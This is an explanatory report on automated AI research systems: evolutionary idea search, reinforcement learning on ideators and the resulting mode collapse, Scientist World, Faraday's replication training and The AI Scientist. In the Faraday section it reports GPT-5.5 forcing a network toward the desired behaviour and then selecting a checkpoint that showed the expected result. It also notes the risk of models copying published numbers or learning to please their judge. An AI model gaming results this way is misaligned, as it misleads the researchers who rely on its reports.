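The researchers first checked how often the executor produced a valid result. When Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 implemented their own nanoGPT ideas, at least 90% ran successfully. On the GRPO task, 84% of Sonnet's ideas ran when Sonnet wrote the code, but only 42% ran when GPT-5 wrote it.

They then ran an evolutionary search with each of these three models, which both proposed and implemented the ideas. Each round had 50 ideas for the GRPO task or 80 for nanoGPT. After the first round, half of the prompts showed the model earlier ideas that had beaten the baseline and asked for variants that combined their strengths. The other half showed it a random sample of earlier ideas and asked for completely different ones. The share of variants then grew over the ten rounds.

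| | GRPO task, accuracy | nanoGPT task, training time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 48.0% | 35.9 minutes |
| Evolutionary search | 69.4% | 19.7 minutes |
| Best human solution | 68.8% | 2.1 minutes |

The best GRPO result came from Sonnet in the second round. Sonnet found that training worked better in this setup with a simpler rule that keeps GRPO's comparison with the group average but drops its cap on individual updates. The rest of the improvement came from tuning the settings.

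The human score of 68.8% comes from a Stanford course on language models, where students competed on the same task with the same time limit. The search's lead of 0.6 points is too small to mean much, because its score is the highest of many hundreds, all measured on the same validation problems that guided the search.

Opus found the best nanoGPT solution in the ninth round. The solution widened some layers, added connections that skip layers, tuned many settings and tested an average of the network's weights over recent training steps. It nearly halved the baseline's training time but still took more than nine times as long as the human record.

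That record came from a much longer effort. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 successive records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. METR attributes most of the speedup to shallow or moderately difficult changes, such as switching to a faster library. The search therefore missed many improvements that didn't require a deep new idea.

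Si and colleagues also compared the search with independent sampling on the nanoGPT task, using GPT-5 and up to 240 ideas for each method. The two methods performed about equally in the first round, and the search was clearly ahead from the next round on. Only Opus kept improving over the ten rounds of search, while Sonnet and GPT-5 levelled off early.

The researchers used a language model to sort the ideas into changes to settings and changes to the algorithm. The table shows the validation losses for nanoGPT, where the baseline's loss was 3.255.

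| Model | Settings, average | Settings, best | Algorithm, average | Algorithm, best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 3.254 | 3.195 | 3.894 | 3.170 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.251 | 3.208 | 3.679 | 3.208 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.329 | 3.147 | 3.419 | 3.141 |

For all three models, changes to the algorithm were worse on average than changes to the settings, but the best algorithm change matched or beat the best settings change. An evolutionary search can work even if many ideas are bad, because it builds on the good ones.

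### Reinforcement learning on the ideator

For the reinforcement learning experiments, Si and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B, a model with public weights, using standard GRPO. They used the reward to train only the ideator. Each task had a single prompt with the baseline code and a request for an improvement. The model responded with reasoning followed by an idea, and the executor received only the idea.

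A training step on the GRPO task tested 256 ideas, each on one processor. A step on the nanoGPT task tested 128 ideas on eight processors each, which would take 1,024 processors if all the ideas ran at once. The reward was accuracy or 1/loss, and an idea whose code failed received 0.

The average reward rose on both tasks, from 0.253 to 0.343 after 40 steps on the GRPO task and from 0.194 to 0.246 after 68 steps on nanoGPT. The best reward in each step fluctuated without a clear trend.

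Even the higher averages are below the scores of the unchanged baseline programs, which are 0.480 on the GRPO task and 0.307 on nanoGPT. The averages include zeros for failed code, so they can rise just because fewer programs fail. If every working idea had exactly matched the baseline, the whole increase would correspond to a drop in the failure rate from 47% to 29% on the GRPO task and from 37% to 20% on nanoGPT. The real ideas varied more, but the rising average alone does not show that the working ideas got better.

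Meanwhile, the model's proposals became much more alike. On nanoGPT, two simple ideas accounted for 51 of the 128 proposals before training and 119 at the end. One was to replace RMSNorm, a way of rescaling the numbers inside a network, with the similar LayerNorm. The other was to average the network's weights over recent training steps. Averaging is a reasonable idea, and Opus's best solution also used it. But Opus combined it with many other changes over several rounds, while Qwen started from the baseline every time.

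The model's reasoning also became much shorter on both tasks, although the ideas stayed about the same length. In other reinforcement learning work, such as DeepSeek-R1, training made the reasoning longer.

### Why the reward favoured simple ideas

The best nanoGPT solution from the evolutionary search had a loss of 3.1407, which gives a reward of 0.318, compared with 0.307 for the baseline. Finding the best known solution therefore raises the reward by only 0.011 over the baseline, while a crash lowers it by 0.307, about 27 times as much. An ambitious idea that would equal the best solution if it worked would need a 96.5% chance of running to have the same average reward as a safe idea that always matches the baseline. On the GRPO task, where the scores are further apart, it would need a 69% chance.

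GRPO then turns these rewards into advantages. A hypothetical example is a group of 128 nanoGPT ideas whose average reward is close to the real average at the start of training.

| Result | Number of ideas | Reward | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code fails | 47 | 0 | −1.31 |
| Matches the baseline | 80 | 0.307 | 0.76 |
| Matches the best solution from the search | 1 | 0.318 | 0.84 |

As in the earlier four-attempt example, the model mainly learns to avoid failing, which here means proposing ideas whose code will run.

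Those tend to be simple ideas. Si and colleagues found that in the first 20 training steps, the 30% of ideas with the longest reasoning failed more often than the 30% with the shortest. They suspect that longer reasoning leads to more complex ideas, which are harder to implement. GRPO discourages the reasoning in a failed attempt along with the idea, so the model would learn to reason less and propose simpler ideas.

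The process then reinforces itself. The reward contains no penalty for repetition, so if a safe idea appears 50 times in a group, all 50 copies make the model more likely to propose it again. The model also receives the same prompt at every step (later systems train on problems from many papers), so one memorised answer is enough to earn a good reward. As the model proposes that answer more often, the group contains fewer unusual ideas and is less likely to include an exceptional one.

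The experiments don't show that evolutionary search is better than reinforcement learning in general. The search used much stronger models, and its prompts included earlier results. The reinforcement learning run didn't reuse earlier solutions or emphasize the best result, and TTT-Discover's training also achieved almost nothing without these two features.

### A better objective or a better implementer

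*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) uses this result as a test question, asking language models which follow-up the original researchers proposed. Claude Opus 4.5 chose a new training objective, citing the high overall execution rate. The smaller gpt-oss-120b chose the expected answer, a better implementer, citing the failures of complex ideas. Si and colleagues recommend work on both.

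A better implementer could help because good ideas go unscored when their code fails. For example, Opus proposed mixing information from the previous two or three tokens into each position before the attention step. This closely resembles a technique from a recent research paper, but the code failed. Other failures involved training an additional model or installing software that the test environment did not support. If no code failed in the invented group above, the single breakthrough would get an advantage of about 11, and the ordinary ideas would get advantages slightly below zero. The contrast would be weaker in practice because working ideas also differ from one another.

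TTT-Discover supports the case for a better objective, because it also gave invalid solutions a reward of 0 and still kept improving. The tasks and models were different, but the result shows that a reward of 0 for failure doesn't have to stop progress.

More recent agents write, run and debug their own code, so the implementer is less of a bottleneck. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports 153 runs with 18 newer models on another version of the nanoGPT contest, which counts training steps instead of minutes. The best agent, using Claude Fable 5, cut the steps from 3,290 to 2,726, compared with a human record of 2,600. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. Most models found similar ideas, and the better ones tested them more carefully. Weaker models sometimes abandoned an idea because their own code had crashed, and giving crashed code a reward of 0 during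 training encourages the same mistake.

Si and colleagues also note that they did not test whether the best ideas work on larger models or other datasets, and that they rewarded ideas only for being effective, not for being novel or interesting. METR has similar doubts about what the nanoGPT contest shows, although the Muon optimizer, which was invented there, has since helped train much larger models such as Kimi K2.

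Yang (2026), who co-led the experiments, includes the evolutionary search in a doctoral thesis, *Continually self-improving AI*. Yang takes a modest view of the achievement, arguing that automated search makes up for weaker ideas by trying far more of them than human researchers could.

### Attempts to keep variety

Si and colleagues tried three remedies on the GRPO task. Adding ideas from earlier steps to the prompt brought no clear gain. Rewarding longer responses stopped the reasoning from shrinking, but the total reward no longer rose. When they penalized ideas that shared many tokens with those from the previous step, the ideas did not become more alike, but the reward rose no faster than before. The researchers stopped all three runs early, so they might have missed a benefit that takes longer to appear.

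The third remedy also measured only wording, and two differently worded proposals can describe the same method. Zou, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *REI* that the difference between wording and method matters. They trained ideators on the history of code changes in software projects, including a recommendation system at the Chinese company Alibaba. A second model, the verifier, provided the reward. It had learned from past results to predict whether a change would help.

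GRPO again narrowed the proposals. Measures of variety in wording changed by only 2–8%, while measures of variety in the underlying methods changed by 18–29%. The reward came from predictions and not from running each new idea, so failing code can't be the only cause of mode collapse. The narrowing was worse with a more accurate verifier. As the verifier's accuracy at ranking pairs of ideas rose from 55% to 83%, the share of the most common family of methods grew from 49.1% to 62.5%. Zou and colleagues suggest that a better verifier reproduces the differences between families more faithfully, so training favours the leading family more consistently.

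Their remedy, called SPOD, labels each idea with its family of methods and corrects the reward:

corrected reward = reward − β × s × φ

Here φ is how far the family's usual reward lies above or below the average for all families, in standard deviations, s is the spread of rewards in the current group, and β sets the strength of the correction. The correction lowers rewards for ideas from families that usually score well and raises them for ideas from weaker families. The best idea from each family in the group keeps its original reward, so the correction mainly affects repetitive variants.

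The next table shows results on a benchmark built from past nanoGPT records, with eight ideas per test case. The first row gives results for the model before reinforcement learning, when it had trained only on successful past changes.

| Training | Share of the most common family | Different families per case | Cases with an idea from the right family |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Past changes only | 41.5% | 3.68 | 78.3% |
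| GRPO | 62.1% | 3.00 | 69.6% |
| SPOD | 33.5% | 3.79 | 91.3% |

Common methods for keeping a model's token choices varied did not prevent the collapse. With one of them, which adds a bonus for randomness, 64.3% of ideas ended up in the most common family.

This benchmark checks whether an idea belongs to the right family, but not whether it works. The percentages in the last column are consistent with a test set of just 23 cases, which would make the gap between 78.3% and 91.3% a difference of three cases. The benefit was smaller on the recommendation system, where a coding agent implemented the ideas and Zou and colleagues measured the results. SPOD raised the share of prompts with at least one useful idea among the top three from 79% to 83%, and the share whose top idea was useful from 68% to 69%.

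*HELIX* (Su, Hao and colleagues, 2026) maintains variety through the pool of earlier solutions instead of the reward. It trains a model with GRPO, choosing starting solutions that have high reward and differ from the rest of the pool. To measure difference, it uses a language model to represent each program as a list of numbers, which makes similar programs easy to identify. HELIX achieved the best result on 17 of 20 tasks, including machine learning, engineering design and circle packing.

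In *Learning to Evolve*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reward a model for how much it improves on an initial solution over several rounds. They report better molecules than ordinary reinforcement learning produces with the same budget. Both systems score code or molecules directly, without a separate implementer, so their results don't show whether the same changes would have prevented the collapse in the Stanford experiments.

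## Scientist World and Faraday: published papers as training grounds

The Stanford group trained its model on one research problem at a time, and a model trained this way mainly learns that problem. Training a model to do research in general takes many different problems, each with a reliable score. Few such problems exist because researchers have mostly built them by hand, from past competitions or a few chosen papers.

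Two projects in 2026 used published papers as a source of tasks for AI. A paper already contains a question, a method and a measured result, so software can turn it into a task. *Grow a Research World for AI-Scientists* (Lu, Konan and Liu, Princeton University, 2026) describes Scientist World, in which an agent tries to beat a paper's method. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) describes Faraday, a model from the AI laboratory Inherent that learned by trying to replicate papers' results.

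### From a paper to an environment

Each converted paper in Scientist World is called an environment. It contains a description of the problem, the data, a program that scores solutions, and a working copy of the paper's method to compare them with. AI agents build it in nine passes over a shared folder, and no person reviews the result. The agents have four roles:

- The reproducer (three passes) implements the paper's method and evaluation, starting from the original code if it is public, and runs experiments until the main result appears. It may use a smaller model, less data or shorter training to save computing, but it has to keep the paper's procedure.
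- The designer (three passes) writes the problem statement and the rules. It decides which metrics should improve and what must stay fixed, such as model size. It also splits the evaluation into a visible part and a hidden part.
- The packager (one pass) makes sure the environment can download everything it needs and run on any machine.
- The verifier (two passes) checks the code, the scores and the rules, and fixes or rejects what doesn't hold up.

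Each agent first checks how far the previous one actually got, and the work goes back a step if the evidence is missing. Work went back at least once in 37% of the environments. The passes rotate among GPT, Claude, MiniMax and GLM models, so that errors one model tends to miss are less likely to remain. Separate software limits each paper to 70 GPU-hours (hours on one graphics processor), though the median paper needed 0.4.

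One environment comes from *Transformers without Normalization*, which replaced the normalization layers in transformer networks with a simpler function, Dynamic Tanh. The paper trained large image classifiers for 300 passes over the data. The agents reduced this to a smaller network and 50 classes of images. A new method must raise accuracy on the same data without pretrained weights, and its parameter count must stay within 5% of the original.

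The problem statement leaves out Dynamic Tanh because some agents have to find their own method. But its question, whether a transformer can train well with its normalization removed or replaced, gives away part of the idea. In the final check, the verifier found a more serious leak in the scoring program, which loaded the reproduced model. This revealed the method and tied the scoring to it. The verifier rewrote the program to score files of predictions, which any method can produce.

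Lu and colleagues report that 99% of the reproduced methods came within a set margin of the published results. The automatic check allows a difference of almost a factor of two, or almost 0.3 on a metric with a fixed range. This loose margin makes sense for scaled-down experiments, but a reproduced method can pass and still be a good deal weaker than the original. In 82% of the environments, the reproduced method beat the paper's own baselines. The other 18% include papers with no baseline that the agents could reimplement.

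### Choosing 1,000 papers

The selection began with 124,816 AI papers posted online between January 2025 and March 2026. A language model, MiniMax M2.7, read the opening of each one and rated its quality from 0 to 100. Among those rated 75 or higher, 21,354 received a closer analysis, which also estimated how hard the work would be to reproduce. The researchers then dropped papers without a measurable method, such as surveys and theory, and papers that looked infeasible. This left 8,987, which they ranked by a formula:

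utility = √(quality/10 × (1 − difficulty/10))

Both ratings run from 0 to 10. A paper with quality 8 and difficulty 2 scores 0.80, while one with the same quality and difficulty 6 scores 0.57. The final 1,000 papers also had to cover smaller research areas. The collection therefore favours experiments that need few resources and have a numerical result to improve, and it represents large-scale training poorly. Another 1,500 or so suitable papers appear each month, so the collection can keep growing.

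### Frontier-Normalized Improvement

Papers report accuracy, loss, error counts and many other metrics, and an improvement of 0.5 can be huge on one and trivial on another. Scientist World combines them into a single score, Frontier-Normalized Improvement (FNI):

FNI = 100 × sum over metrics of [weight × gain / (spread × b)]

The gain is how much the new method improves on the reproduced one, and it is negative if the new method is worse. The spread is the standard deviation of the gains that a fixed group of frontier models achieved on the same metric, which puts all metrics on a common scale. The weights add up to 1 and reflect how central each metric is to the paper's claim, with some extra weight for metrics that separate the models well. The divisor b is the average absolute value of the group's combined scores on that paper, and it stops papers with large swings from dominating the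 average.

Suppose a paper has two metrics and b is 0.5.

| Metric | Weight | Gain | Spread | Weight × gain / spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| Second | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.4 | −0.25 |

The last column adds up to 0.15, so the FNI is 100 × 0.15 / 0.5 = 30. The loss on the second metric is only a quarter the size of the gain on the first, but it cancels more than half of that gain because the frontier models differed less on the second metric.

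A score of 0 means the new method is as good as the reproduced one. Lu and colleagues treat 100 as the frontier group's level, which is accurate only when nearly all of the group's models beat the paper. If three models had combined scores of 1, 1 and −1, b would be 1 and their average FNI only 33. FNI also doesn't show the absolute size of an improvement. If every frontier model raised accuracy by about a tenth of a percentage point, a new method that did the same would score about 100.

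### How often agents beat the paper's method

Testing every model on 1,000 environments would cost too much, so the researchers used ten that need little computing. They tested 16 models from seven companies, with up to 30 GPU-hours per attempt. Agents given the reproduced method improved on it in 84% of attempts, and agents given only the problem beat that method in 74%. Anthropic's Fable 5 had the best average score at improving existing methods, and Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 were the top two at designing new ones.

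Lu and colleagues overstate the result when they describe the 74% as surpassing human researchers. The agents competed against a version of the human method that other agents had rebuilt, often at a smaller scale. The original researchers never tuned their method for that version, while the agents had up to 30 GPU-hours to tune theirs and could check their progress on the visible data. Some models may also have remembered the published solutions, since the test used papers from 2025 and early 2026. Falck and colleagues list knowledge cutoffs of December 2025 for GPT-5.5 and January 2026 for Claude Opus 4.8, both of which were tested.

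Most gains carried over to the hidden data. Only 8% of the runs that improved a method, and 5% of those that designed one, beat the paper on the visible part but fell below it on the hidden part. Computing time and the number of turns had almost no relation to the score. A language model's ratings of research quality had a correlation of 0.89 with the scores, but some of that agreement is built in, because one of its five criteria was how far the metric had moved.

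### Training a small model on stored attempts

Scientist World stores each attempt's ideas, code, logs and scores so that they can be used for reinforcement learning. Lu and colleagues used these records to train Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, to propose ideas. A model that small can't carry out a whole study, so GPT 5.6 Sol implemented Qwen's ideas.

In the first stage, supervised training, Qwen learned to imitate 1,000 examples, each pairing a task description with the reasoning and final idea from an earlier attempt. Before training, the researchers removed invented results from the reasoning.

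The second stage applied GRPO to 1,500 ideas that already had scores from real experiments. Unlike in ordinary GRPO, the model generated no new attempts. Training made one pass through this fixed set, comparing each idea with others for the same paper. For 723 of the ideas, the reward subtracted the gap between the visible and hidden scores, to discourage overfitting.

An earlier version of this stage changed each idea's probability in proportion to its advantage, without a limit. The probability of a bad idea can always go lower, so training kept pushing it down until the model broke. The final version uses GRPO's usual cap on these changes, measured from the model's probabilities after supervised training.

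The researchers set aside ten papers for the test. They took one idea per paper from each version of the model, and GPT 5.6 Sol implemented each idea once, for 30 runs in total.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Median FNI | Mean FNI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before this training | 41.2 | 51.5 |
| After supervised training | 83.9 | 62.8 |
| After GRPO | 106.3 | 89.9 |

Both averages rise at each stage, as one would expect if the training works. But with only ten ideas per version, two or three lucky runs could shift these figures a lot. Supervised training added more to the median (43 points, against 22 for GRPO), while GRPO added more to the mean (27 points, against 11). Because each idea was run only once, it's also impossible to tell a poor idea from a poor implementation. I think the table is decent evidence that the fully trained model proposes better ideas than the original, but weak evidence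 about the size of the gain or how much of it came from GRPO.

The table also reflects the implementer's skill. Even the untrained model's ideas had a median well above 0, which is the level of the papers' own methods. GPT 5.6 Sol was told to follow each idea faithfully but could optimize the details, and Qwen had learned from attempts by much stronger models.

Papers can also supply training text without any experiments. For *IdeaTrail*, Guo (2026) worked backwards from finished papers and proposals to produce 1,170 records of how a researcher might have arrived at them. One model writes the searches, notes and candidate ideas step by step. A second model is given the final proposal and checks that its contents don't appear too early. Such records could be used for supervised training like Qwen's first stage, but they contain no measured results, so they can't supply an execution reward.

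### Replication as a training task

Replicating a study takes judgment, because papers leave out details and the original experiment is often too large to repeat. A replication also has no ready-made score, because a smaller experiment should produce somewhat different numbers from the published ones, and an agent could match those by copying them from the text.

Falck and colleagues built Replica, a set of 310 replication tasks, from 100 well-known papers. Gemini 2.5 Pro found the figures that show results and removed one for each task, and people then inspected every task. The agent receives the rest of the paper and the missing figure's caption. It has an hour and one-seventh of an H200 graphics processor to run the experiment, at a reduced scale if necessary, and draw the figure. The 242 training tasks come from machine-learning papers, and the 68 test tasks come from papers that apply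 AI to sciences such as chemistry and weather forecasting.

The reward comes from a language-model judge. For each task, Claude Opus 4.7 first writes a rubric without seeing the missing figure. The rubric covers resemblance to the original figure, support for the paper's claim, faithfulness to its method, use of the available time, and honesty. One task concerns a 2002 paper that compared two kinds of recurrent network on a timing problem. An agent gets full marks for method if it builds both networks and trains them on that problem. It gets about half if it uses the same standard network for both, and none if it switches to an unrelated problem.

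The judge is Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.5. It has ten minutes to read the agent's files and full record, compare the new figure with the original, and optionally rerun code. It scores each quality from 0 to 1, and the reward is the average.

To test the judge, the researchers had experts rank six attempts at each of ten tasks and measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The judge's agreement with the experts was 0.19, which means they ordered about 60% of pairs the same way. Agreement was 0.30 between two experts, and 0.15 between the experts and a simpler judge without task-specific rubrics. These figures may be unusually low, because the researchers chose tasks on which the two judges disagreed. Where the judges disagreed, experts sided with the rubric judge 63% of the time, which was not statistically significant.

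The rubric judge's clearer advantage is consistency. Averaging three of its verdicts reduced noise as much as averaging eight from the simpler judge. This consistency helps GRPO, which depends on differences in score between attempts. However, a consistent judge can also make the same mistake every time.

### How Faraday learned

Faraday started as Qwen3.6-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters. It plans the experiments, instructs Codex to write the code, and interprets the results. Each training step covered ten tasks, with eight attempts at each.

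Under standard GRPO, a good early decision and a later blunder in the same attempt get equal credit. Falck and colleagues therefore had the judge divide the credit among turns, each of which is one round of reasoning and action. For example, if an attempt has an advantage of 1.2 and two turns of 100 and 300 tokens, judge weights of 2.5 and 0.5 give the turns advantages of 3.0 and 0.6, and the average over all tokens is still 1.2. In practice, the judge gave more credit to early and middle turns, and to turns that delegated work to Codex.

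The researchers changed the set-up several times during training, partly to save money and partly for stability.

| Steps | Set-up or change |
| --- | --- |
| 1–100 | 30-minute tasks, GPT-5.4 mini as the coding model, one verdict per attempt, equal credit for all turns |
| 101–382 | Higher numerical precision and a higher learning rate |
| 383–489 | 60-minute tasks, GPT-5.5 as the coding model |
| 491–635 | Three verdicts per attempt, separate credit for each turn |
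| 636–659 | Corrected captions in 17% of tasks |

Two other training runs failed. One continued from a late version of Faraday but went back to equal credit, and the reward collapsed after about 50 steps. Equal credit had worked for the first 489 steps, so it doesn't always cause a collapse. The other run trained Qwen to write all the code itself. This version did worse than Faraday at the same stage, despite having twice as long for each task, and collapsed after about 300 steps.

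### Faraday's results

Falck and colleagues compared Faraday with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, giving each eight attempts per task. Faraday's average score was higher than both other models' on 73% of the machine-learning tasks and 60% of the science tasks. Faraday had trained on those machine-learning tasks, so the science result is better evidence of its general ability. On the science tasks, its average score was 6% above Claude's and 8% above GPT-5.5's.

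Before training, the same Qwen model with the same access to Codex scored lowest of all the systems tested, so the training raised its scores. A better prompt doesn't seem to be a substitute for training, since the researchers spent 24 rounds automatically optimizing GPT-5.5's prompt with little effect.

However, the judge that graded this comparison also supplied the reward during training, so Faraday may partly have learned to produce what that judge scores highly. In a second study, experts blindly ranked one attempt from each of the three systems and put Faraday first in 29 of 41 rankings. The researchers included only cases in which the judge had scored Faraday at least 0.2 points above both rivals. The experts therefore mostly agreed with the judge when it clearly favored Faraday, but the study can't show whether they would prefer Faraday's work in general.

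On some tasks, Faraday clearly did better science. For another figure from the 2002 timing paper, the networks at first failed to learn. Codex tried to set the network by hand, but Faraday stopped it and worked out a training procedure that succeeded. GPT-5.5 on its own steered the network towards the desired behaviour, then picked a saved version that showed the expected result. The researchers chose these examples from the tasks with the largest margins, so they aren't typical.

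Faraday was also tested on harder variations. It beat Claude on five of eight full-scale replications, with one attempt each and up to eight hours and eight processors. It beat GPT-5.5 on 19 of 20 tasks based on altered papers. Half of those papers had a new claim, usually the opposite of the original. An honest experiment may well contradict such a claim, and nobody had checked the judge against human opinion on these tasks, so high scores on them are hard to interpret.

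Faraday failed to replicate several results that the researchers are confident are sound, so its failures are not good evidence against a paper. Its successes also need careful interpretation, because the training papers are well regarded and most of their results probably hold. An agent could therefore do well by expecting every claim to be true. The rubrics give credit for reporting a mismatch honestly, but Falck and colleagues acknowledge that a larger collection would include results that don't replicate and would need judges able to recognise them.

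Researchers who wrote four of the original papers also looked at Faraday's work. They praised parts of the implementations and one clever task design, but criticised a test problem that was probably too easy, poor passages in a write-up and needlessly convoluted code.

### Why these models may have avoided the Stanford collapse

The training failures in these two projects differ from the mode collapse at Stanford, where the average reward kept rising while the ideas became more alike. The final training runs for Qwen3-8B and Faraday did not break down, and several differences from the Stanford set-up could have helped.

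| | Stanford | Scientist World | Faraday |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model trained | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.6-27B |
| Training tasks | One per run | Multiple papers | 242 figures |
| Supervised stage first | No | Yes | No |
| Attempts used for training | New ones at each step | 1,500 stored ideas | New ones at each step |
| Reward | Accuracy or 1/loss, with 0 for failed code | Measured results, compared within each paper | Average of five judged qualities |
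| Debugging after a crash | No | Yes | Yes |

A model trained on a single prompt can earn a reward every time by repeating one safe idea. Averaging a network's weights, one of the two ideas that became dominant in the Stanford work, would be useless for most of Faraday's tasks, because each paper calls for a different method. But Faraday also gets that method from the paper, so its stable training doesn't show that a model can keep inventing varied ideas of its own.

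Scientist World's fixed set of ideas may matter as much as its number of papers. The stored ideas don't change when the model does, so safe ideas can't crowd out the rest of the training data as they did at Stanford. Training was also much shorter. The Stanford runs tested about 10,000 ideas on one task and 8,700 on the other, whereas Qwen3-8B went through 1,500 once, in fewer than 100 updates. If it trained for longer on new ideas of its own, those ideas might still become less varied.

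Failed code probably also had less influence than at Stanford, where zero scores for crashes favoured simple ideas. Every stored idea already had a measured result, so the training data contained no such zeros. Faraday could use Codex to fix a crash, and its judge gave partial credit for unfinished work.

The supervised stage may also have given Qwen3-8B a wider range of ideas to start from, because the model first imitated attempts by other, mostly stronger models. Si and colleagues suggested that their base model's lack of variety could have contributed to the collapse.

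Neither project compared training the same model on one task and on many with all else equal, so the benefit of many tasks remains a plausible guess. The Scientist World test could also have missed a mode collapse, because one idea per paper can't show whether the model would propose nearly the same thing every time. A higher average doesn't rule out collapse, since the Stanford runs also raised their average. A better test would draw perhaps 50 ideas per paper from each version of the model, run them all, and compare the best scores and the number of distinct methods.

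## The AI Scientist: from idea to reviewed paper

Scientist World and Faraday start from papers people have already written, while The AI Scientist produces new ones and automates more stages of research than any system described so far. After a user names an area of machine learning, the system proposes an idea, searches the literature, writes and runs the code, plots the results, writes a paper in conference format and reviews it.

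The AI Scientist goes from idea to reviewed paper by chaining prompted language models, each working on the previous one's output. The system doesn't train these models on its results, so it doesn't get better at running experiments as it produces more papers. The review score mainly lets the developers compare versions of the system.

Developers at Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, and at universities including Oxford and British Columbia released the first version of The AI Scientist in 2024. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) presented a more open-ended version in April 2025. The main account is now *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which *Nature* published in March 2026 and covers both designs.

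### Starting from a human template

The first design needs a template, a small working experiment that a person has written in advance. For example, one template trains a small language model on the works of Shakespeare. The user also supplies one or two seed ideas. A language model then proposes variations and extensions, and rates each from 1 to 10 for interest, novelty and feasibility. To check novelty, it searches Semantic Scholar, an online index of papers, for up to ten rounds and discards ideas that look too similar to published work.

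A coding assistant called Aider edits the template to run up to five experiments in sequence. Each experiment can run for up to two hours, and if one crashes, Aider can try to repair it up to four times. The system keeps notes on every result. Aider later uses these notes and the plots to fill in a blank paper section by section, with up to 20 rounds of searching for references.

*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a longer version of the *Nature* paper by the same developers, reports tests of four models on three templates. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, producing 81 finished papers from 154 ideas at roughly $10–15 per paper. The system's own reviewer gave these papers average scores of about 3 out of 10. The best one scored 5, or "borderline accept".

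### Searching a tree of experiments

In the second design, the system writes its own starting code and usually picks datasets from a public collection. It first drafts a proposal that resembles a paper's abstract, searching the literature as it writes. It then runs the experiments in four stages.

| Stage | Purpose | What ends it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Preliminary investigation | Build a simple working version | The code runs without errors |
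| 2. Tuning | Find good settings | Training curves settle and the code runs on at least two datasets |
| 3. Main research | Carry out the proposed experiments | The budget of experiments runs out |
| 4. Ablations | Remove parts to see which ones matter | The budget of experiments runs out |

The rule for stage 2 comes from the main text in *Nature*. The supplement to the longer version gives a different rule, under which the code has to beat a baseline on metrics that a language model chose right after proposing the idea, so the system sets its own standard for passing. None of the rules depends on whether the experiments have answered the research question.

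Within each stage, the system builds a tree in which each node is one experiment, with its plan, code, measurements, figures and any error messages. A language model writes the plan and code, and the program runs for up to an hour. If it crashes, the software marks the node as buggy. If it finishes, a second model that can read images inspects the plots, and the software also marks the node as buggy if this model finds a problem such as a missing legend or a misleading axis.

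The system then extends several nodes at once. With a fixed probability it tries to repair a buggy node, and otherwise it tries to improve a promising working one. A language model uses the nodes' measurements, training curves and plots to decide which are promising. At the end of a stage, a model selects the best node, which becomes the root of the next tree. The system also repeats selected experiments with different random seeds to compute averages and error bars.

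For the workshop papers described below, the budget was 21 nodes in the first stage and 12 in each of the others. Larger budgets seem to help. When the developers increased the total for the last two stages from 4 to 32 nodes, the automated reviewer's scores went up, but the scores for each budget came from 30 reviews of only six papers on three ideas.

In this design, a reasoning model writes the whole paper in one go and then revises it. The image-reading model checks whether captions match their figures and whether the same figure appears twice. The full process takes between several hours and about 15 hours.

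### Testing the automated reviewer

The reviewer is OpenAI's o4-mini, prompted with the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. It writes five independent reviews of a paper. The same model then acts as the area chair, weighing the reviews and deciding whether to accept the paper. It reads only the text of the finished paper, not the code or experiment logs.

Lu, Lu and colleagues compared its decisions with real ones from ICLR, another leading conference. They used 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024, which the model might have seen in training, and a separate set from 2025, which it could not have seen. For a human benchmark, they used a 2021 experiment in which NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees, and they treated one committee's decisions as the correct answers for the other.

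| | Human committee | Automated, 2017–2024 | Automated, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 73% | 65% | 63% |
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 69% | 66% |
| Rejected papers it would accept | 17% | 45% | 52% |
| Accepted papers it would reject | 52% | 17% | 17% |

Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on accepted and rejected papers, so a reviewer can't score well by rejecting nearly everything. By ordinary accuracy, rejecting every paper from 2017 to 2024 would have scored 65%. The automated reviewer's balanced accuracy matches the human committee's, and the developers conclude that it performs about as well as people.

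However, the last two rows show that the automated reviewer makes very different mistakes from the human committee. The human committee rejected many papers that the other committee had accepted, while the automated reviewer accepted about half of the papers that ICLR had rejected. Wrongly accepting papers is the more worrying mistake when judging papers from an automated system.

Small changes to the prompt can also trade one kind of error for another. In a test with single reviews, telling the model to reject when uncertain cut wrongful acceptances from 45% to 18% but raised wrongful rejections from 15% to 41%. The choice of model matters even more, with GPT-4o wrongly rejecting 88% of accepted papers.

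The comparison with people is only approximate because the two conferences received different papers. The developers also had the final versions of accepted ICLR papers but the original versions of rejected ones, which may have made the two groups easier to tell apart.

### The workshop experiment

The developers also submitted papers for human review at an ICLR 2025 workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", which invites papers on why deep-learning methods fail. ICLR's leadership, the workshop's organizers and an ethics board at the University of British Columbia agreed to this. Reviewers knew that some submissions might come from an AI system, but not which ones, and could decline to review such papers.

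The workshop reviewed 43 papers, three of them from The AI Scientist. One received scores of 6, 7 and 6, for an average of 6.33, which put it above the average acceptance threshold and in roughly the top 45% of submissions. The organizers said they would very likely have accepted it. The developers withdrew it after the first round of review, as they had agreed in advance, because they did not want to set a precedent before researchers had settled on rules for such papers. The other two papers did not reach the threshold.

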